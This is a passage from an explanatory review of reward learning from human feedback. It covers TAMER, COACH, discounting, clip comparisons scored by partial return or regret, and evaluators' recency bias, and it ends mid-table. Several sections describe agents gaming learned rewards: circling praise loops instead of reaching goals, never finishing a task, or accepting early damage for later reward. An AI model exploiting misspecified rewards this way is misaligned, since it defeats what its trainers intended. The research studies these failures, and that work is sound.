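Trainers did adapt to γ. At γ = 0, all trainers gave more reward than punishment, but at 0.99 and 1 most gave more punishment. One trainer in the 0.9 group reported that the robot barely responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked. In each group, no trainer whose ratio of reward to punishment was above a certain threshold got the frog to the water even once, and this threshold fell as γ rose. Trainers therefore had to be harsher than they naturally were to succeed at high values of γ.

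Adapting was rarely enough to remove the loops. Of the 42 reward models, 35 (83.3 percent) contained at least one positive circuit, which would have trapped an agent with a γ of 1. (The 2014 article's summary of its experiments gives 86.6 percent, but its detailed results and the earlier conference paper both give 35 of 42.) Even among trainers who mostly punished, half created a positive circuit.

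### Letting the task continue

When an agent avoids the goal because praise stops there, one remedy is to let the praise continue. In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, Knox and Stone changed the maze so that reaching the water sent the frog back to the start, and the program treated all the trips as one endless task. The frog could then keep earning reward by repeating the route to the water, as it could by stepping back and forth. If the start in the example above is three steps from the goal, a full lap earns 1, 1 and 5, an average of 2.3 per step, while stepping back and forth averages 0.25.

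A trainer's general generosity also stops affecting how courses of action rank in an endless task with γ below 1, because adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1−γ) to the return of every course. In a task that ends at the goal, a positive constant adds more to the return of courses that take longer. Comparisons of equal-length clips leave this constant undetermined, which matters for the same reason.

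The repair worked. With 20 to 23 trainers per group, agents at γ = 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 performed about equally well. Only agents at γ = 1 did worse, and the difference was not quite significant. The 0.99 group had the highest rate of full success. Knox and Stone describe the result as the first successful training of a far-sighted agent by live human reward.

The researchers then tested what the successful agents had learned. Of the 19 trained at γ = 0.99, 18 could reach the water from all ten test cells off the best route. When the researchers blocked that route, 9 of the 19 found another way, compared with one of 12 agents at γ = 1, one of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none below 0.9. The far-sighted agents may have visited more of the maze during training, which would partly explain the first result. But the tests suggest that a far-sighted agent can learn where the trainer wants it to go, while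 a short-sighted one learns which moves the trainer approves of.

This depended on a maze small enough for the program to update every cell between moves. In larger tasks, a planner usually has to concentrate on states near the agent. When Knox and Stone used such a planner in the continuing maze at γ = 0.99, the median time to the first success rose from 70 steps to 250. They think praise was again responsible. All values start at zero, so praise makes places the agent has already visited look better than places it has never considered. The agent therefore stays near the places it has visited and never reaches the part of the maze where the trainer could reward it for approaching the water.

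Mountain car showed a similar limit. Making the task continuous improved performance at every γ from 0.3 upwards, but agents with this kind of planner still did much worse when γ was above 0.9 than when it was lower.

In another experiment, Knox and Stone added a pit closer to the start than the water was. In the original maze, a trainer could succeed by punishing everything, because the agent would then take the quickest way out, through the water. With the pit added, constant punishment sends the agent there instead. The continuing version with the full planner again did best. In the version that ended at the water or the pit, the weaker planner reached the water more reliably than the full one. Knox and Stone suspect that the weaker planner did better because the objective was wrong and it planned too poorly to find the positive circuits that would have achieved it.

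Their advice was to use a low γ in practical applications and to leave far-sighted learning in continuing tasks for research.

### Counting the future twice

Far-sighted agents may fail because of double counting as well as generosity. If a trainer already considers an action's consequences before pressing a key, an agent that adds the rewards of later steps counts those consequences again. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) notes that TAMER's way of choosing actions makes sense if each press estimates the action's long-run value, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards (written Q* in reinforcement learning).

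Suppose that only reaching the goal has value, worth 10, and that the trainer discounts by a factor of 0.9 per step. The agent is next to the goal. Entering has a long-run value of 10. Stepping back puts the goal two steps away, so its value is 10 × 0.9² = 8.1, and stepping forward again has a value of 9. An agent with a γ of 0 compares 10 with 8.1 and enters. An agent with a γ of 0.9, the same as the trainer's, adds up the discounted values along the loop, gets (8.1 + 0.9 × 9)/(1 − 0.81) = 85, and circles, even though the trainer has made no mistake.

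| What a press measures | Enter | Step back | Step forward again | γ = 0 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | 10 | 0 | 0 | Enters, but has no guidance two steps away | Enters |
| Long-run value | 10 | 8.1 | 9 | Enters | Circles |
| Shortfall from the best action | 0 | −1.9 | 0 | Enters | Enters |

The right γ therefore depends on what trainers mean by their presses. A γ of 0 does not imply that trainers are impatient, because a TAMER agent can follow a 19-step route if the trainer has the end of the route in mind. But if the trainer does not anticipate a consequence of an action, the press will not reflect it, and an agent with a γ of 0 has no other way to take it into account.

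### What people mean by praise

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) tested whether people treat praise as something a learner will try to collect. They asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house without entering a garden. Participants rated individual moves covering the whole map, on a scale from a mild shock to a few treats. One six-step loop went up the path and back through the garden. For 36 of the 39 participants, the ratings along this loop summed to a positive number, so a reward-collecting dog could have gained a net reward each time it completed the loop.

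The participants believed that dogs care about future praise. 92 percent said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all. They rewarded the loop anyway, which suggests that they used praise to tell the dog a move was right and did not consider that the dog might exploit it.

Participants used their ratings in different ways. Seventeen people mostly rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 17 rewarded the dog for being on the path, even when it was walking away from the house, which is hard to interpret as an estimate of long-run value. Only one person's ratings suited a dog that maximises reward.

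When 37 other people trained a single dog over eight simulated days, 24 still gave feedback that added up to a positive total around the loop, but they praised correct moves less as the dog improved. Ho, Cushman and colleagues later developed the same contrast between praise as a message and praise as an incentive in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*.

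MacGlashan and colleagues found that the same move can earn praise or punishment depending on what the learner did before. Their participants also trained a virtual dog, which was secretly following a script. In the last of three rounds, every dog took a safe but roundabout route. If the dog had previously walked straight through forbidden cells, people gave its first step an average of 9.8 on a scale from −50 to 50. If it had taken the roundabout route all along, they gave −18.3, and if it had previously taken the best route, −10.8. The researchers conclude that feedback resembles the advantage function:

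A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q is the long-run value of the action and V is the long-run value of continuing the learner's current behaviour. Praise therefore measures improvement and falls to zero as the learner adopts the better action. For a learner that already behaves perfectly, A is the shortfall in the last row of the table above.

When trainers praise a good action less over time, TAMER can treat the action as worse than before and unlearn it. COACH, an alternative by MacGlashan and colleagues, has no reward model. Positive feedback directly makes the agent's recent actions more likely, negative feedback makes them less likely, and no feedback leaves them unchanged.

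COACH also lets feedback reach further into the past than TAMER's fixed window. It multiplies an action's share of the feedback by a factor λ for each step back, which has the same form as the recency factor b. With λ = 0.9, an action ten steps earlier gets 35 percent of the weight of the latest one. The program keeps several values of λ for the trainer to choose from, so an evaluator can set the time weight deliberately. The designer still has to estimate the reaction delay. MacGlashan and colleagues' robot used 0.2 seconds, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) found that just over a second suited its task and trainers.

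*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) compares algorithms under three kinds of feedback, because a designer can't know in advance which kind a trainer will give: immediate reward, a signal of whether the action was correct, and advantage. In simulations on a ten-by-ten grid, TAMER did badly with immediate reward because it treats feedback as already accounting for future consequences. The paper also shows that the original COACH does not apply the task's discount factor, γ, so it behaves as if γ were 1 and can choose a distant reward when the task's γ favours a nearer one. The revised version of COACH multiplies each update by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the episode began, and the paper proves that it converges under all three kinds of feedback.

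Part of their analysis assumes that feedback never stops. In that case, they argue, an agent that maximises the discounted sum of "correct" signals, each worth 1, will learn the intended behaviour, because acting correctly forever earns 1 + γ + γ² and so on. The argument fails if the episode ends at the goal. With γ = 0.9, an agent next to the goal earns 1 by entering it, but 0.9/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 4.7 by stepping away and returning to the same spot forever, even though every second step earns nothing.

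## Comparing short clips of behaviour

A live trainer has to watch for as long as the agent is learning, which is impractical when the agent needs thousands of hours of practice. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem in 2017 by asking people to compare recorded clips. Unlike live trainers, people who evaluate clips don't see how the task turns out, so they have to guess what happened next or leave it out of their judgment. In at least one simple game, people seem to guess. An evaluator who gives extra weight to the end of a clip may therefore be showing a memory bias or making a sensible forecast.

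### One and a half seconds of a robot

Christiano and colleagues used 1.5-second clips for eight simulated robotics tasks. With 700 human comparisons, their agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. They used 1.7-second clips and 5,500 comparisons for seven Atari games, with more mixed results. In Qbert, the agent never learned to beat the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing.

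The researchers found that the reward model learned more from a longer clip than from a shorter one, but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on. Beyond a certain length, judging time grew in proportion to the clip's length, and the researchers tried to use the shortest clips for which this was true. They chose this length to save evaluators' time, and the delay between an action and its consequences did not affect the choice.

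The agents' effective horizons were longer than the clips the evaluators saw. An Atari clip had 25 steps, while γ = 0.99 gave the agent an effective horizon of 100 steps. Robotics clips had 15 to 60 steps, and the horizon was 200. This mismatch does no harm if evaluators judge only what happens in the clip, because the reward model then learns what each step is worth and the agent can add up steps over any period. If evaluators also allow for what they expect to happen later, the learned reward already includes those expected outcomes, and an agent with a long horizon counts them twice.

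The instructions told evaluators to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." For Atari, they added that it didn't matter how the agent had got into its situation. Two of the robotics tasks also had a rule for combining moments, under which a good ending would not make up for a bad start. Evaluators were to prefer a robot arm that stayed at an intermediate distance from its target throughout the clip over one that spent part of the clip near the target and part far away.

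Evaluators sometimes looked beyond the events in a clip. In the driving game Enduro, the agent earns points by passing other cars, but evaluators tended to reward any progress towards passing one. The agent trained on their judgements did better than one trained on the game's own score with a comparable algorithm. This was because the score-trained agent rarely passed a car by chance and so had little to learn from.

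Recent methods still use short clips. *PAWS* (2026) uses fixed-length clips because people find it hard to judge long trajectories reliably. *SP3O* (2026), which learns from clip comparisons without a reward model, samples its clips from a discounted distribution, so the engineer's choice of discount factor γ affects which parts of a trajectory evaluators compare.

### Partial return and regret

The usual reading of a comparison is that people prefer the clip with the higher partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people respond to regret instead, meaning how far the actions in the clip fall short of the best possible ones. Let V*(s) be the value of state s, the return an agent would collect from there by acting as well as possible. If actions have certain outcomes and there is no discounting,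 the two quantities are

partial return = r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁

regret = V*(start) − (partial return + V*(end))

Regret is therefore the value the agent could have had at the start, minus what it collected and what it can still collect. The choice formula stays the same, with regret in place of the sums:

P(evaluator prefers clip 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret₂ − regret₁)))

Suppose an agent is ten steps from a goal and every step gives a reward of −1, so V* is −10. In one clip the agent takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2. After the two good steps the remaining value is −8, so the regret is −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0. After the two bad steps the remaining value is −12, so the regret is 4. An evaluator who judges by partial return has no preference between the clips, while one who judges by regret picks the good steps 98 percent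 of the time.

Knox and colleagues also give an example in which the two models rank two clips in opposite orders. One clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. In the other, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a scrape and 100 for a crash.

| | Heading for the wall | Escaping with a scrape |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the start | 0 | −1 |
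| Partial return | 0 | −1 |
| Value at the end | −100 | 0 |
| Regret | 100 | 0 |

Partial return favours the car that is about to crash, because nothing bad has happened yet.

When luck affects outcomes, Knox and colleagues define regret as the sum of V*(s) − Q*(s, a) over the steps, where Q* is the expected long-run value of an action before its outcome is known. Under this definition, buying a lottery ticket is a mistake even in a clip where the ticket wins.

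### What people chose in a delivery game

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught participants a game in which a van drives around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars and hitting a sheep cost 50, and either ended the trip. Each move cost 1 or 2 dollars depending on the road surface, coins earned a dollar, and roadblocks cost a dollar. Participants then compared pairs of three-move clips. The researchers kept 1,812 comparisons from 50 people, after dropping 93 others who failed a comprehension test or at least once preferred a clip where the van hit a sheep.

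Each model's score is its average −log P on comparisons that were not used to fit it. The last column converts this score into the typical probability the model assigned to the choice a person made.

| Model | Average −log P | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Separate weights for start, rewards and end | 0.548 | 58% |

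Regret did better, though no model predicted individual choices well. For the last row, the researchers fitted a weight to each part of the regret formula. The weights were −0.18 for the value of the start state, 0.34 for the rewards inside the clip and 0.32 for the value of the end state, so a dollar that the van could still earn after the clip counted 94 percent as much as a dollar earned during it. Under partial return, the weights for both state values would be zero.

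The start state's weight was only about half what regret requires, so people did not fully allow for where the van began. If two vans each made three perfect moves, with every move costing 1 dollar, but one started five moves from the destination and the other eleven, an evaluator with these weights would prefer the van that started closer about 70 percent of the time. An agent could thus get credit for a good position that it owed to luck or to events before the clip.

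Modelling regret brought only a modest practical gain. With about 180 comparisons or more, both models always produced a nearly optimal agent in this game, and the regret model's main advantage was that it reached that level more often with fewer comparisons. In simulations, the regret model did worse with labels generated by partial return than the partial return model did with labels generated by regret, so regret may be the riskier assumption where people judge only what they see. The participants had also practised the game and knew every reward, which made it easier for them to estimate what would follow a clip.

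### A memory bias or a forecast

Experiments on pain and on other people's records suggest that evaluators may overweight a clip's ending. The delivery game suggests that they care where the clip leaves the agent. Both would make the end of a clip count for more, but a designer needs to correct for the first and preserve the second. Correcting for recency throws away information about consequences if evaluators were judging what would happen after the clip. If they were only overweighting the ending, a designer who reads their judgments as forecasts trains the agent to finish clips well.

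The fitted weights can't show which explanation is right, because Knox and colleagues used one weight for all the rewards inside a clip, which would hide any preference for late rewards. The clips were also only three moves long, which left people little time to forget anything.

An experiment could separate the explanations by varying the order of rewards within a clip independently of what follows the clip. In one set of comparisons, both clips would have the same start state, end state and rewards, but a bonus of 2 would come at the first step in one clip and at the third in the other. Regret without discounting predicts no preference. With a recency factor of 0.8, the early bonus counts for only 1.28, and people should pick the clip with the late bonus about 67 percent of the time. Roughly 65 independent comparisons would give a good chance of detecting that preference.

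In the other set, both clips would have the same start and the same rewards in the same order but end on different squares. One square would have a short road to the goal, and the other would have a long one. The experimenter would then swap the two roads and show the same clips to new evaluators. If people are forecasting, the new evaluators should prefer the other clip. If people are only giving more weight to late rewards, the swap should not change which clip they prefer.

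A simpler option is to tell evaluators that the task stops when the clip does. They would then have no need to weight the ending as a guide to what happens next, but they might weight it more because it is final. Fredrickson's pairs of strangers gave the last conversation more influence when they believed it was final.

### What short clips leave out

Even with perfectly consistent evaluators, comparisons may not contain the information the agent needs. In the simplest case, each clip is one step long. Its discounted partial return is γ⁰r₀, which equals r₀ for every γ, so patient and impatient evaluators give the same labels.

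Much chat training uses single-step clips in which the step is a whole reply. Suppose one reply is worth 5 but leads to a next turn worth 1, while another is worth 4 and leads to a next turn worth 4. Over both turns the totals are 5 + γ and 4 + 4γ, so the second reply is better whenever γ is above one third. An evaluator who judges each reply by its immediate reward prefers the first, whatever γ is. Developers can set γ = 1 within a reply, as Lambert describes, and still treat each turn as a separate task, which has the same effect as setting γ = 0 across the conversation.

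Longer clips contain some information about γ. If people prefer a reward at the first step to the same reward at the second, a modeller can infer that γ is below 1, assuming that people judge clips by partial return and that memory isn't distorting the weights. Knox and colleagues suggest that hyperbolic discounting may fit clip comparisons better than a constant γ, though they call their advice on discounting speculative.

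If people compare clips by regret, the discount factor γ affects even the labels for one-step clips, because regret depends on V* and Q*, which include the discounted future. Knox and colleagues prove that, in this case, unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of clips identify a reward function and discount factor with the right optimal behaviour. The comparisons don't necessarily recover the evaluator's own γ, since different combinations of reward and γ can lead to the same behaviour.

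Comparing clips by partial return can also fail to show which course of action is better when one lasts longer than a clip. Suppose an agent can leave a task at once for a penalty of 100 or take a 26-step route with a penalty of 3 per step. The route is better because its penalties total 78. If the penalty per step is 3.9, the total is 101.4 and the agent should leave at once. But the penalties for 25 steps of the route total 75 or 97.5, both less than 100, so an evaluator who compares 25-step clips without error makes the same choices in either case. Knox and colleagues show how to construct such a task for any clip length.

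Real evaluators make more errors when two clips are nearly equal, so the frequency of errors indicates the size of the difference. But this inference assumes that people err exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts.

In Knox and colleagues' simulations, lengthening the clips from one step to as many as 20 clearly improved learning when the labels followed partial return. It made little or no difference when the labels followed regret, presumably because each step's label already reflected what came later.

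### A constant that nobody sees

Suppose a reward model adds a constant c to the true reward of every step. For clips of n₁ and n₂ steps, the difference in partial return becomes

(S₁ + n₁c) − (S₂ + n₂c) = (S₁ − S₂) + (n₁ − n₂)c

If the clips are equally long, the last term is zero and c disappears, which leaves the zero point of the reward open.

Take the agent that is ten steps from its goal, with a true reward of −1 per step, and let c be 2. In one three-step clip the agent moves freely, and in another it hits an obstacle that costs an extra 1. The true sums are −3 and −4, and the learned sums are 3 and 2. The difference is 1 in both cases, so the predicted chance of choosing the clean clip is 73 percent in both. No number of such comparisons would expose the error. For an agent that can decide when to finish, though, the error reverses the task:

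| Added per step | Reward per step | Finish in 10 steps | Finish in 15 steps | Never finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −10 | −15 | no lower limit |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 15 | no upper limit |

With the true reward, the agent finishes as quickly as it can, but with 2 added to the reward at each step, it never finishes. A discount factor below 1 doesn't prevent this. At γ = 0.9, finishing in ten steps gives a discounted return of 6.5, while continuing forever gives 10.

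Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by fixing the length of episodes. Their robots could no longer end an episode by falling over, and received a penalty instead. This works only if the designer can prevent the agent from ending the episode. They also rescaled the learned rewards to an average of zero, which sets the constant by a convention that may be wrong for a task the agent should finish quickly.

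Another remedy is to include clips that end early and count every step after the end as zero. The clips then differ in effective length, so the term (n₁ − n₂)c no longer vanishes. Knox and colleagues tested how much this matters by removing such clips from their human data. On a scale where random driving scores 0 and perfect driving scores 1, the agent based on partial return then scored −12.7, while the agent based on regret scored 0.999. Regret is less vulnerable because adding a constant to every step's reward changes which actions count as mistakes. If every step really earned 1, reaching the goal would be a mistake, and evaluators who followed regret would mark it as one.

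### Sums, averages and duration neglect

Averages and sums rank equally long clips in the same order, so to find out which rule people use, a designer has to ask them to compare clips of different lengths. Such comparisons could also reveal the constant c.

Duration neglect makes the answers to those comparisons unreliable. Suppose an evaluator compares a ten-step clip with a fifteen-step clip, and every step in both is worth −1. The shorter clip's total is higher by 5, so an evaluator who sums the rewards would choose it 99 percent of the time. An evaluator who averages them gets −1 for both clips and chooses at random. If the designer assumes partial return and fits a reward r per step, an even split requires 10r = 15r, so r must be 0. This in effect adds 1 to the reward for every step, which removes the agent's incentive to finish.

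In the cold-water experiment, 22 students chose the longer trial and 10 chose the shorter. If a designer fitted the Bradley-Terry formula to those choices and treated the first minute of both trials as identical, the extra half minute of pain would get a total reward of ln(22/10), or about 0.79, and an agent trained on that reward would prolong the episode.

Three-move clips on a grid may be short enough for people to notice a missing move. People are least likely to take length into account when episodes are longer, which is also when the designer most needs to know how they treat it.

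### Mistaking advantage for reward

If people judge by regret but the training software assumes they judge by partial return, the reward model learns an approximation of the optimal advantage, Q*(s, a) − V*(s), instead of the reward (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, 2024). The optimal advantage is zero for the best action in a state and negative for every other.

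Using an exact advantage as the reward is harmless. In the ten-step task, a step forward scores 0, waiting scores −1 and a step back scores −2. For every γ, the best possible return from any state is 0, which the agent gets by moving forward. It doesn't need to look ahead, because each score already accounts for future rewards. In simulations, agents learned faster from the advantage than from the true reward, which may partly explain why methods based on partial return have worked so well.

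A learned advantage is never exact, however, and equal-length comparisons don't determine its zero point either. If 2 is added to each score, moving forward earns 2 and waiting earns 1. An agent next to the goal can then enter for 2 or wait forever for 1/(1−γ), which makes waiting another positive circuit. A far-sighted agent, with γ above 0.5, waits. An agent with a γ of 0 still enters, because 2 is more than 1.

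Knox and colleagues therefore recommend that the agent take the action with the highest learned advantage. If designers treat the advantage as a reward instead, clips that continue past the end of the task with zero reward bring the highest advantage in each state closer to zero, but not all the way, so an arbitrary bias towards ending or prolonging the task can remain. All the comparisons in these simulations came from the regret formula, so the results show what would happen if people followed it exactly.

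The same argument can justify how developers train chat assistants. Ignoring later turns is an arbitrary choice if a reply's score is an immediate reward, but if the score is an advantage, picking the highest-scoring reply is correct and γ doesn't matter. However, an advantage depends on what follows the reply, which the evaluator has to imagine. Consequences that evaluators don't foresee are missing from the score, as they were for TAMER.

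### Changing how people judge

Designers can also try to make evaluators fit the preference model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested three ways of doing this in versions of the delivery game. They showed each clip's partial return or regret beside the clip, taught people to calculate one of the two, or changed only the question. The control question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to judge by partial return, they asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", and to encourage them to judge by regret, they asked which path reflected "better decision-making".

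| Intervention | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | 39 to 43 | Clear | Clear |
| Training in the same game | 10 | Clear | Clear |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Clear | None |
| Changing the question | 9 | Small | Not significant |

Displaying the number is only a proof of concept, because a designer who could calculate it would already know the reward. Training is more practical, but people who had learned to calculate regret did not carry it over to a new game with spaceships. They reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned partial return. The control group's preferences were also close to regret without any training, which left less room for improvement.

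Closer agreement with the assumed model did not always produce a better agent. People trained in partial return followed the model more closely, but agents that learned from their comparisons did worse than agents that learned from the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to gaps in what partial return can identify. If the clips lack the information needed to determine the constant, evaluators who judge strictly by the sum don't supply it, while untrained evaluators supply some of it by thinking about where the van is heading.

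A question can also have unintended effects. In a version with tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, the researchers asked which path people would "prefer to start with", hoping people would consider the van's actual prospects after the clip, including good or bad luck. The only significant shift was towards regret, which does not account for luck.

The evidence for the effects of wording comes from nine or ten people per group, and the statistical tests treat each comparison as independent, although one person's answers tend to be alike. But in the allocator game, too, the wording of a question could change time weights. Evaluators asked about "immediate outcomes" are being told to give no weight to anything after the clip. Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors much the same instruction, to judge only what happens in the clip, so the contractors' judgements may have been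 closer to partial return than those of people who are simply asked which path they prefer.

### Beliefs about what the agent will do next

Regret assumes that the agent will act perfectly after the clip ends, but an evaluator may have good reason to expect otherwise. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) replaces the optimal advantage with the advantage for an agent that behaves as the evaluator expects.

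Their main example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road away from it. Suppose the short road carries a time penalty of 5, the long road carries one of 15, and going over the edge adds a penalty of 50. If the car falls with probability p, the short road has an expected penalty of 5 + 50p, so it is better only when p is below 0.2. Two evaluators with identical values and perfect memories could therefore disagree about a clip that ends with the car at the edge of the cliff, if one expects a skilled driver and the other a clumsy one.

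Dandekar and colleagues confirmed in a human study that priming people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. In their simulations, assuming a perfect agent was often a mistake, and performance was usually highest when evaluators' beliefs were close to what the agent could achieve after training. An evaluator who rewards the cliff road because an expert could handle it may end up with an agent that tries the road and falls off.

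This complicates the experiment with the two roads. The weight on a clip's end could vary between evaluators, or change over time, because of what people have seen or heard of the agent. An evaluator who has watched a robot fall fifty times may give little weight to a promising position at the end of a clip, and that label stays in the data after the robot has learned to walk. On Atari, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new labels would have enough influence as the agent's behaviour changed. If evaluators' beliefs about the agent affect their judgments, discarding old labels also removes some outdated forecasts of what it will do.

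## Learning rewards from judgments of whole episodes

An evaluator who watches a whole episode doesn't have to guess what happens next, and there is no future value to add at the end. They therefore have one less legitimate reason to give the end extra weight than someone who watches a clip. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses a model of choice in which people add the future value of a clip's last state to the rewards they saw. The regret model is the same except that it also accounts for the clip's starting state. Participants in the delivery game were roughly midway between the two models, giving the starting state about half the weight that regret requires.

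Judging whole episodes puts the agent's early steps further from the moment of judgment. If evaluators give more weight to recent steps, but the training software is built on the assumption that they weighted every step equally, the agent can learn to neglect negative effects that occur early in an episode.

### End-weighted labels and an equal-weight model

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tests reward-learning methods on simulated evaluators with various human failings. One evaluator compares clips by a recency-weighted sum with b = 0.9, because a person may remember and focus more on the end of what they watched. *RIME* (2024) uses the same kind of evaluator. The value of 0.9 was assumed rather than estimated from human judgments. Lee and colleagues call this evaluator "myopic" and write its recency factor as γ, although a person who is short-sighted about the future would give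 the most weight to the beginning.

The reward models in these tests add up their predictions with equal weights. Lee and colleagues measured how well the resulting agents performed but did not derive what such a model learns from end-weighted labels. The derivation below rests on assumptions rather than data from people.

Suppose an episode has T steps, uₜ is how good step t was in the evaluator's eyes, and the evaluator's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with this judgment in place of the plain sum:

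J = Σ b^(T−t) uₜ

The reward model assumes a plain sum, Σ r̂ₜ. If the agent's observations reveal the time, the model can give the same event a different reward at different times. It then fits the evaluator's choices perfectly by learning

r̂ₜ = b^(T−t) uₜ

The agent maximises the discounted sum of these learned rewards, which is

Σ γᵗ b^(T−t) uₜ = b^T Σ (γ/b)ᵗ uₜ

The factor b^T is the same for every course of action, so it doesn't affect what the agent does. The agent behaves as if its discount factor were γ/b, which is above 1 when b is less than γ.

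With γ = 0.99 and b = 0.81, the combined factor is 1.22 per step, so a reward ten steps later counts about 7.4 times as much as the same reward now. The value of 0.81 is only illustrative, because it is the estimate for participants in the allocator game who learned late that they would have to choose, and a round of payments is not equivalent to a step of a robot's movement. The table shows other combinations.

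| Weight of a reward ten steps later, relative to one now | b = 1 | b = 0.95 | b = 0.9 | b = 0.81 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 1 | 2.9 |
| γ = 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 7.4 |
| γ = 1 | 1 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 8.2 |

Suppose a robot can do 5 points of damage now to gain 1 point ten steps later. With γ = 0.99 and b = 0.81, it values the gain at 7.4 and does the damage. An impatient robot makes the opposite mistake. With γ = 0.81 and training labels that have no recency weighting, it won't give up 1 point now to prevent a loss of 5 ten steps later, because it values that loss at only 0.6.

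The two distortions cancel when γ equals the evaluators' recency factor, b. If b is 0.9, an engineer who chooses γ = 0.9 for purely technical reasons would get an agent that weights every step equally. Raising γ to 0.99 to make the agent more far-sighted would make it undervalue early steps.

The derivation assumes that evaluators see whole episodes of equal length, that they share one recency factor, and that there are enough comparisons to determine the rewards. It also needs observations that reveal the time within the episode. A clock would do, but so would a falling battery level, the number of dishes left to wash or the robot's position along a route. Without such information, the reward model can't give late steps more reward than early ones, and the bias has a different effect.

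### Clips cut at random points

When a designer cuts short clips at random from long runs, a given state appears near the start of some clips and near the end of others. A reward model that isn't given a step's position in the clip learns roughly the step's value multiplied by the average weight, which is 0.37 for a 25-step clip with b = 0.9. Shrinking every reward by the same proportion doesn't change which behaviour is best, so most of the bias becomes noise in the labels.

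The noise can be considerable. If the rewards at different steps were unrelated, an evaluator with b = 0.9 would disagree with one who used the plain sum in about 20 percent of comparisons of 25-step clips and 29 percent for 50-step clips, the two lengths that Lee and colleagues used. The disagreement should be smaller in practice, because real rewards usually change gradually and a clip with a good ending tends to be good throughout. Lee and colleagues found that agents often did poorly when simulated evaluators made accidental errors or chose partly at random. They did not single out the end-weighted evaluator as a cause of poor performance, which is loosely consistent with the averaging argument.

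Cutting clips at random can still leave a bias when events come in a fixed order. Suppose event X is always followed immediately by event Y, both are worth 1, and everything else is worth 0. Evaluators see two-step clips and have a recency factor of 0.5, so they give the first step half the weight of the last. They score a clip that ends with X at 1, a clip of X then Y at 1.5, and a clip that starts with Y at 0.5. A reward model fits all three scores by assigning 1 to X and 0.5 to Y. The evaluators' preference for endings favours the earlier event because X gets full weight when it appears without Y, while Y gets half weight when it appears without X.

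### Reward models with a memory

Recency weighting can also be described as a running impression that the evaluator updates at every step. If h is the impression so far, then after a step worth u it becomes bh + u, and the impression after the last step is the judgment J. The change at each step is

u − (1 − b)h

With b = 0.81 and an impression of 4, a step worth 0.5 changes the impression by 0.5 − 0.76 = −0.26. A mildly good step therefore lowers a high opinion, just as the mildly pleasant final years lowered ratings of the wonderful life. A reward model that kept track of h could reproduce these judgments for episodes of any length, without being given the length in advance.

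*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) develops non-Markovian reward models, in which the reward can depend on what happened earlier, not only on the current state and action. The models keep a hidden state, update it with each new observation, and use it to help predict the reward. The hidden state can represent a fact about the environment that the observations omit, or something in the evaluator's mind, such as a mood or a memory bias.

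The training method comes from multiple instance learning, in which a program learns from labels for whole collections of items rather than for each item. Here the collection is a trajectory, the items are its steps, and the label is a score for the whole trajectory. The program adjusts the hidden state's update rule and the predicted step rewards until the rewards add up to the score.

Early and colleagues used five simulated tasks. In one, a treasure zone gives a reward only if the agent has already collected a key, and the observations don't show whether it has. A model without memory predicted the trajectory scores with a mean squared error of 7.8. The version with memory that did best across the tasks had an error of 0.4. In two of the tasks, agents given the learned rewards and the hidden state did better than agents given the true reward and the missing information, perhaps because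 the learned signals were easier to learn from.

All the scores in these tests came from a program that had access to the true reward. The researchers added errors by swapping labels between trajectories. On nearly every measure, they had to swap at least 30 percent of the labels before the best model did as badly as the memoryless model with perfect labels. But random swaps are unlike a consistent preference for endings, and none of the five tasks included a biased evaluator. The experiments therefore don't show whether a model can recover a person's recency factor, although they do show that it can learn that a key matters.

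### Learned weights on human labels

Kim and colleagues used human labels in their work on Preference Transformer, the network that learns a weight for each step from the whole clip. The researchers provided the labels themselves by comparing three-second clips of 100 steps, so the study did not test judgments of whole episodes. For most tasks they made between 100 and 500 comparisons. They also adapted the best network from Early and colleagues to learn from comparisons, and tested it with the human labels. The table gives the average scores of agents trained on each reward model, with human labels and with simulated labels that always favour the clip with the larger plain sum of rewards.

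| Reward model | Mazes, human | Mazes, simulated | Walking and hopping, human | Walking and hopping, simulated | Robot arm, human | Robot arm, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory, equal weights | 20 | 26 | 62 | 80 | 73 | 77 |
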